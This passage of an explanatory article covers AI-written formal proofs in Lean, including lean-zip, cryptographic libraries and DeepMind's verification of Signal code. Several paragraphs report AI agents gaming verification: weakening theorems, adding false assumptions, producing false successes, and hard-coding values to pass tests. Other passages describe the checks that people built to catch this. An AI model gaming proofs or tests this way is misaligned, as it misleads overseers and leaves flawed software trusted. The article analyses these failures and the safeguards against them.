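The theorems do not cover timing leaks. The programmers write the code so that its running time should not depend on secrets, and Microsoft separately tests the compiled program for such leaks on x86-64 processors.

This is still a closer connection than Cedar's. If an engineer changes a line of `reduce` or any other verified function, the Lean model changes too, and any proof that no longer holds will fail. A bug in Charon or Aeneas could still make the Lean function differ from the Rust one, and the kernel would then accept a correct proof about the wrong function. The team reduces this risk by running some tests in both languages.

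Agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for the project. At first the team needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026 an agent took about a week to specify, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people then spent a few days reviewing the work. Ho and colleagues put the average cost at a few dozen dollars per line of Rust, which would come to roughly half a million dollars for all 16,680 lines. The models still tried to cheat by weakening a theorem or adding a false assumption, so people had to read the main statements but could skip the proofs.

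### Where AI provers needed people

The company Runtime Verification used a similar approach with less capable tools. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes its work on eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, systems that produce short proofs that a computation ran correctly. The team used Aeneas for some pieces and Hax, another translator, for others. The Ethereum Foundation paid for the project.

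The engineers' closest link to a mathematical specification is a proof covering a step that combines two values of a polynomial. They proved that none of the step's 13 checked arithmetic operations overflows, given stated limits on the inputs, and that the result matches the definition in ArkLib, a Lean library for such protocols. However, Aeneas could not handle the generic production function, so they rewrote its core as a simpler Rust function and verified that instead. They describe the two functions as equivalent but do not report a proof, which leaves a gap between the verified code and the production code, much like Cedar's.

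The engineers stated six theorems about a function that decides how far each round of a protocol shrinks its data. An AI prover called Aleph proved two of them, both upper limits on the function's result. The other four still had placeholders instead of proofs in May 2026. AI handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic well, but people had to write the specifications, choose the right algebraic lemmas, decide what to assume about outside code, and find loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop.

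Two theorems are a very small sample, and the division of labour has already shifted, with agents at Microsoft now writing loop invariants too. The translator, Hax, is a more lasting concern. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences between some Rust programs and Hax's translations of them, and they limited their own work to simple functions where they consider Hax reliable.

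Aeneas also has only limited support for unsafe Rust, in which the programmer must uphold some memory rules that the compiler normally enforces. Google's zerocopy team is building Anneal, a tool to let developers write Lean specifications in comments beside unsafe code, prove what they can, and state their assumptions about the remaining unsafe operations as axioms.

### Breaking a program into small proof obligations

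All these projects need a way to turn a long program into statements that can be proved in Lean. Ho and colleagues simplify a function from ML-KEM and call it `reduce`. It finds the remainder of `x` modulo 3,329 without a division. The function multiplies `x` by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits of the product to get a quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times that quotient from `x`. For `x` = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671.

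A verification-condition generator steps through such a function and produces the statements that together imply it is correct. In this case, the statements are that neither multiplication overflows, that the subtraction does not go below zero, and that the result is the remainder, provided `x` is less than 6,658. These statements involve only arithmetic and no longer refer to the program. Aeneas has its own tools for this step, and Lean includes a generator called `mvcgen` for programs written in Lean's imperative style.

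Automatic tools then try to prove the conditions. `grind` keeps a shared record of known facts, merges expressions that must be equal, and passes new facts between specialised solvers for integers, algebra and other areas. `bv_decide` handles fixed-width binary numbers by turning a statement about them into a true-or-false formula about individual bits. It gives that formula to a SAT solver, which handles a simpler kind of problem than the SMT solver behind Cedar Analysis. `bv_decide` suits code like FrodoKEM's comparison, where correctness depends on which bits remain after a shift.

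Generating the conditions turned out to be a bottleneck. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, designed a tiny programming language to expose the problem. Its test programs read a number into `b`, copy it to `a`, and then double `a` and subtract `b` from it. The last two commands are written out `n` times.

So `a` equals `b` again after each pair. The theorem is that after `n` pairs, `a` still equals the input and memory has not changed. A person sees this at once, but Lean has to apply a rule for every command, and in its default framework, MetaM, the time this took grew faster than the program's length.

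Lean's goal contains the rest of the program and a record of the updates made to variables so far. Generators built on MetaM used tactics designed for people, such as `apply` and `intro`, which can re-examine large parts of that goal at each step. If each of `n` steps takes time proportional to `n`, the total time grows with n², so a program ten times as long takes a hundred times as much time.

The FRO responded with SymM, a framework for stepping through programs, which first appeared in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) in February. SymM stores each repeated expression only once and matches rules by their shape before trying slower checks. Its version of `intro` skips the type inference that the ordinary version performs. When a goal splits, the resulting goals can share the facts that `grind` has already derived. On Erbsen's challenge, SymM's running time grew linearly up to `n` = 1,000.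 That is a good result, but the test is deliberately simple because its programs have no branches, which can multiply the number of cases to prove.

Velvet, a verifier built in Lean that works much like Dafny, used to run about three times slower than Dafny. After an FRO intern moved it to SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three, according to the Lean FRO's preliminary results. If the results hold up, they weaken one of the main practical reasons to prefer Dafny, which is its speed. Dafny's users also have to trust much more software than Lean's small kernel.

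### What the FRO has yet to finish

The Lean FRO had planned to release a new version of Lean's `do` notation, the imperative style that `mvcgen` works on, by July 2026. The current roadmap still lists its completion as future work, including support for writing specifications and proofs inside the program. The developers also plan to improve the verification-condition generator, make SymM faster, and let users combine `grind` with `bv_decide`. They want both tools to fail quickly on goals they can't prove and report why, which matters more now that AI agents call them often.

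The roadmap gives no date for moving Aeneas to SymM beyond "in the future". Meanwhile, Ho and colleagues use a command that splits a long function into smaller ones and proves that the result is equivalent to the original. This was enough for SHA-3, whose main loop performs hundreds of steps, but the Lean FRO expects verifying something as large as Signal to be too slow without SymM.

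## Proofs written by AI: a compression library and Signal

Published standards specify what each algorithm in SymCrypt must return, so it is clear what an agent has to prove. Most software has no such standard, and AI writes a growing share of it. In his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura argues that this software should come with proofs and that AI should write them too.

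### De Moura's argument

His first premise is that AI produces code faster than people can review it. He cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. Reviewers missed serious bugs even before AI sped up coding. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, went undetected through two years of code review and exposed the communications of millions of people.

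De Moura argues that tests don't solve this, because a system that writes code to pass a test suite can overfit to it. Anthropic's compiler, for example, hard-coded some values to pass its tests. He grants that checking a general rule on random inputs would probably have caught this, but he thinks a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed way of testing. A proof covers every input, so there is no sample to overfit to.

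The next premise is that AI makes proofs easy to produce, which became plausible only recently. In 2025, researchers tested language models on Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code 61.4% of the time but a successful proof only 3.6% of the time, with one attempt per task, according to the abstract quoted in *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI*. By June 2026, the Lean FRO (2026) had reported an AI-assisted verification of the borrow checker of Move, a programming language with rules about references much like Rust's. The verification took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

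If proofs take little effort, the main work left for engineers is to specify what the software should do. De Moura suggests a shortcut in which a person and an AI together write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent. Cedar's Lean model serves as the slow program, but Amazon tests the equivalence instead of proving it.

The argument is strong up to this point, but it depends heavily on the specification. De Moura gives the example of an AI that rewrites an encryption library. The new code passes every test, but its running time depends slightly on the secret key, so an attacker can learn about the key by timing it. A proof that the running time never depends on the key would rule this out, but only if somebody asks for it. Neither the theorems about SymCrypt nor the later ones about Signal cover timing.

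### Can an AI game a proof?

De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true if the statement is fixed and the checker is sound. The kernel bugs of summer 2026 showed that the checker can fail, and an agent with access to the project's files may be able to change the statement.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an agent that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries using Verus, a verifier for Rust code. Some of its apparent successes were false. The developers attribute these to misplaced trust in the agent and poor control of its context, not to a lack of proving ability. They now let the agent write only the body of each proof, while people write the statements. Automatic checks reject any change that weakens a claim, adds to what users must trust or breaks another module. The developers acknowledge that these checks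 stop only the kinds of cheating they were built to detect.

The company Axiom uses Lean's comparator to guard against the same behaviour. Its engineers still manually review the specification and the translation of the code into Lean, because comparator can't check whether a theorem was worth proving.

### Do verified components compose safely?

De Moura also claims that verified components can be combined safely. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. If both are verified against a shared specification, he writes, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction".

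Within Lean this is largely right, because a proof that relies on another component's theorem must first establish the theorem's conditions, as with `increment`.

But the guarantee covers only properties that the shared specification mentions. Suppose a compressor always preserves its data and a cipher hides everything about a message except its length, so each meets its own specification. A browser uses them to compress a secret login cookie together with text chosen by an attacker, and then encrypt the result. When the attacker's text matches part of the cookie, the compressor finds a repetition and the encrypted message gets shorter, so the attacker can guess the cookie piece by piece by watching the lengths. Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated this attack, called CRIME, in 2012. A shared specification that limited what the length may reveal would have exposed the conflict, but someone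 specifying a compressor on its own has little reason to think of it.

Proofs made in different tools can also be inconsistent with each other. De Moura reports that a group at the National University of Singapore used Veil, a Lean-based tool, to verify Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a result. The group found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia that had gone unnoticed across two tools.

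### lean-zip and its main theorem

De Moura's chief example is lean-zip. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, had Anthropic's model Claude convert zlib, a compression library written in C and used in many programs, into Lean. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and worked with very little human guidance. It first wrote a readable Lean version, then ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The last step, still under way in February, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the first.

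With shorter names, the main theorem is:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
  (h : data.size < 2^30) :
  decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte (2^30 bytes) at any compression level and then decompress the result, you get the original back. The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the zlib format. It ensures that the proof's "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps a function may take, doesn't run out. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

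The theorem covers the same Lean functions that the compiler turns into the running program, so lean-zip has no separate model that could stop matching the code, as Cedar's could. Users still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. The theorem does not cover the original C library. De Moura says passing zlib's tests confirmed that the two libraries behave the same, but by his own argument tests cannot confirm that.

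The theorem is also much weaker than it looks. These two functions satisfy it:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray :=
  data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray :=
  .ok data
```

A compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged satisfy the round-trip specification, but they never make a file smaller. Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would not fix the specification, because no lossless compressor can shorten every file. There are 256^n different files of `n` bytes and fewer shorter files, so a compressor that shortened all of them would have to give two files the same output, and no decompressor could recover both. A better specification might limit how much a file can grow and require the output to follow the zlib format.

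The format matters because people mostly decompress files that other programs made. The round-trip theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed. If its compressor and decompressor implemented the format with the same mistake, they would still satisfy the theorem, but neither could exchange files with ordinary zlib. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, or limit how much memory a small file may take up once decompressed. lean-zip has further proofs about its parts, including its checksum and its Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes. These proofs cover some of what the round-trip theorem leaves out, but that theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip is a correct replacement for zlib.

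Ordinary tests can cover some of what is missing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a method for having AI agents write security software in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the language Ada. It combines proofs with official test values, timing measurements, and trials in which the new program exchanges data with established ones such as OpenSSL. Of these, only the trials check how the program behaves with other people's software, which the round-trip theorem does not cover.

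### 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported kernel bug #14576, tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, he says he first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the attack would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

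In about 105.8 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two other bugs:

- **A crash in the archive parser.** A ZIP file states how large its compressed contents are. lean-zip's parser believed this number and tried to reserve that much memory, so a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes crashed the program. No theorem covered the parser.
- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.** To store `n` bytes, the runtime reserves `n` + 24, using 64-bit arithmetic. If `n` is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime therefore reserved a tiny block of memory and then tried to read a vast amount of data into it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

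A malicious ZIP file could trigger both bugs because the parser never compared the stated size with the actual size of the file. That check would have protected lean-zip from both, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the overflow.

Gopinathan calls the absence of memory errors the remarkable result. It is good evidence for writing such libraries in Lean, but weaker evidence for the value of the theorems, because Lean, like many modern languages, prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs. The unverified parser had no memory errors of its own either. Claude, which had no information about the proofs, also attributed the absence to Lean's type system. Testing the theorems' contribution would require looking for wrong output, for instance by comparing lean-zip with zlib on millions of files.

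The Lean FRO divides the work differently in its Hex project, where people write the specifications and AI writes both the code and the proofs. People can also omit a requirement, such as that a compressor make data smaller, but at least someone other than the AI writing the proofs has thought about what the program is for.

### Two projects to verify Signal

Signal is much harder to verify because its protocol has to keep messages secret from an attacker who controls the network and may at some point steal a user's keys.

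On 20 April 2026, at a workshop in Paris, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a joint project with Signal. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes it as a challenge to the community. The aim is to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean, using Aeneas to translate the code. Slides by the foundation's Tegmark (2026) show an example from curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. The library splits each large number across five 64-bit numbers, and its arithmetic is optimised for speed, so a reader can't easily see whether it is correct.

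In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about Signal's code that its system AlphaProof Code had produced. This project appears to be separate from Signal Shot. The paper's nine authors all work at Google or Google DeepMind, neither of which is among Signal Shot's three partners. The groups know each other, since two of the authors, Swarat Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli, serve with de Moura on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science that Signal Shot uses.

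The main technical difference is that Signal Shot's proofs start from the Rust source code, while AlphaProof Code's start from the machine code that the Rust compiler produces.

### How AlphaProof Code works

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe a system with four parts. An agent, guided by people, writes specifications in Lean. A formal model defines what instructions do on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones. For example, it has to define `ADD` as putting the sum of two registers into a third and wrapping round when the sum is too large. A team of prover agents then works on the proofs without supervision. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so a prover can't make its task easier by changing the theorem.

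The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in a four-week project. The description attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million", but the post itself gives over six million. The lower number may come from an earlier stage of the work, and the paper's figure of 6.5 million is more precise.

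The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the announcement in his blog post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), and a commenter asked who was going to read it all. Most of it doesn't need a human reader, because the kernel checks every step of the proofs. People do need to read the roughly 26,000 lines that are trusted rather than proved, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. There is one such line for every 250 lines of proof. The agents also audited the proofs and picked out about 1% of the codebase for a person to review.

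### What DeepMind proved about Signal

The proofs cover PQXDH, the handshake that sets up a conversation, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys afterwards. Chaudhuri and colleagues list four main properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two users agree on.
- **Authentication:** a message really comes from the person it appears to come from.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The phones derive each new key from the last by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and delete the old one.
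- **Post-compromise security:** someone who copied the keys and then lost access to the phone soon cannot read new messages, because the two phones keep mixing fresh secrets into their keys.

The team used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker can intercept or replace messages but can decrypt them only with the right key. A computational proof, which is more realistic, allows the attacker any feasible calculation and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its building blocks, such as the cipher. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. The handshake's protection against future quantum computers, the "PQ" in PQXDH, is therefore supported only by the more idealised symbolic proofs.

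The team found no new flaws. To check that the theorems could detect a real one, it put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into test copies of the program. AlphaProof Code then proved that each copy violated a security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the copies secure, which might only have meant that the provers weren't good enough. It also rules out the problem with the do-nothing compressor for those theorems, since at least some bad programs fail them. Two bugs are still a small sample, and the team knew in advance what they were.

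### From the tested binary to a phone

DeepMind verified a small Linux command-line program, not the Signal app itself. The program uses Signal's library libsignal to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. Because the proofs are about its machine code, they don't rely on the Rust compiler having translated it correctly. But the phone apps are compiled separately, so their users still have to trust the compiler. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the researchers expect their results to carry over to the apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged.

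One reason to continue with Signal Shot is that a proof about the Rust source applies to every device for which someone compiles it, provided the compiler is correct. A proof about machine code is stronger for that one program, but a new version of the library or the compiler can change the instructions, and the agents may have to redo much of the work. DeepMind verified libsignal 0.105.4, and Google told Wired that its method needs a great deal of computing power.

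The proofs also leave out group chats, using one account on several devices, leaks through timing or power consumption, and key generation. Key generation is a serious omission because if a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages without breaking any part of the protocol that DeepMind verified. WhatsApp also uses the Signal protocol, but the project did not cover its code, so the proofs give no direct assurance about it.

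Other AI-written proofs cover far more software but establish much weaker properties. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. One result is that certain single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size, though they could still give wrong answers.

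### Who checked the specifications

Runtime Verification objects that a machine-checked proof covers only its model and its specification. The objection is right, though the company has an interest in making it: it sells verification work and, according to its *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, plans to take part in Signal Shot. If DeepMind's model of AArch64 described one instruction wrongly, Lean's kernel would still accept proofs that are correct for the model but might not hold for a real processor.

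In de Moura's account of lean-zip, a designer states a property and the AI turns it into a precise formal statement. Claude also chose the one-gigabyte limit by itself. The main theorem is short enough for any programmer to read and notice what is missing, which may be why the do-nothing compressor is so easy to think of.

Nobody can understand Signal's specifications at a glance like that. DeepMind says human experts reviewed all of them, but a mix of AI models helped write them, and the announcement calls the reviewers "our experts". Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased his confidence in the code. DeepMind has published all of the Lean files, so cryptographers outside the project can now read the 26,000 trusted lines themselves.
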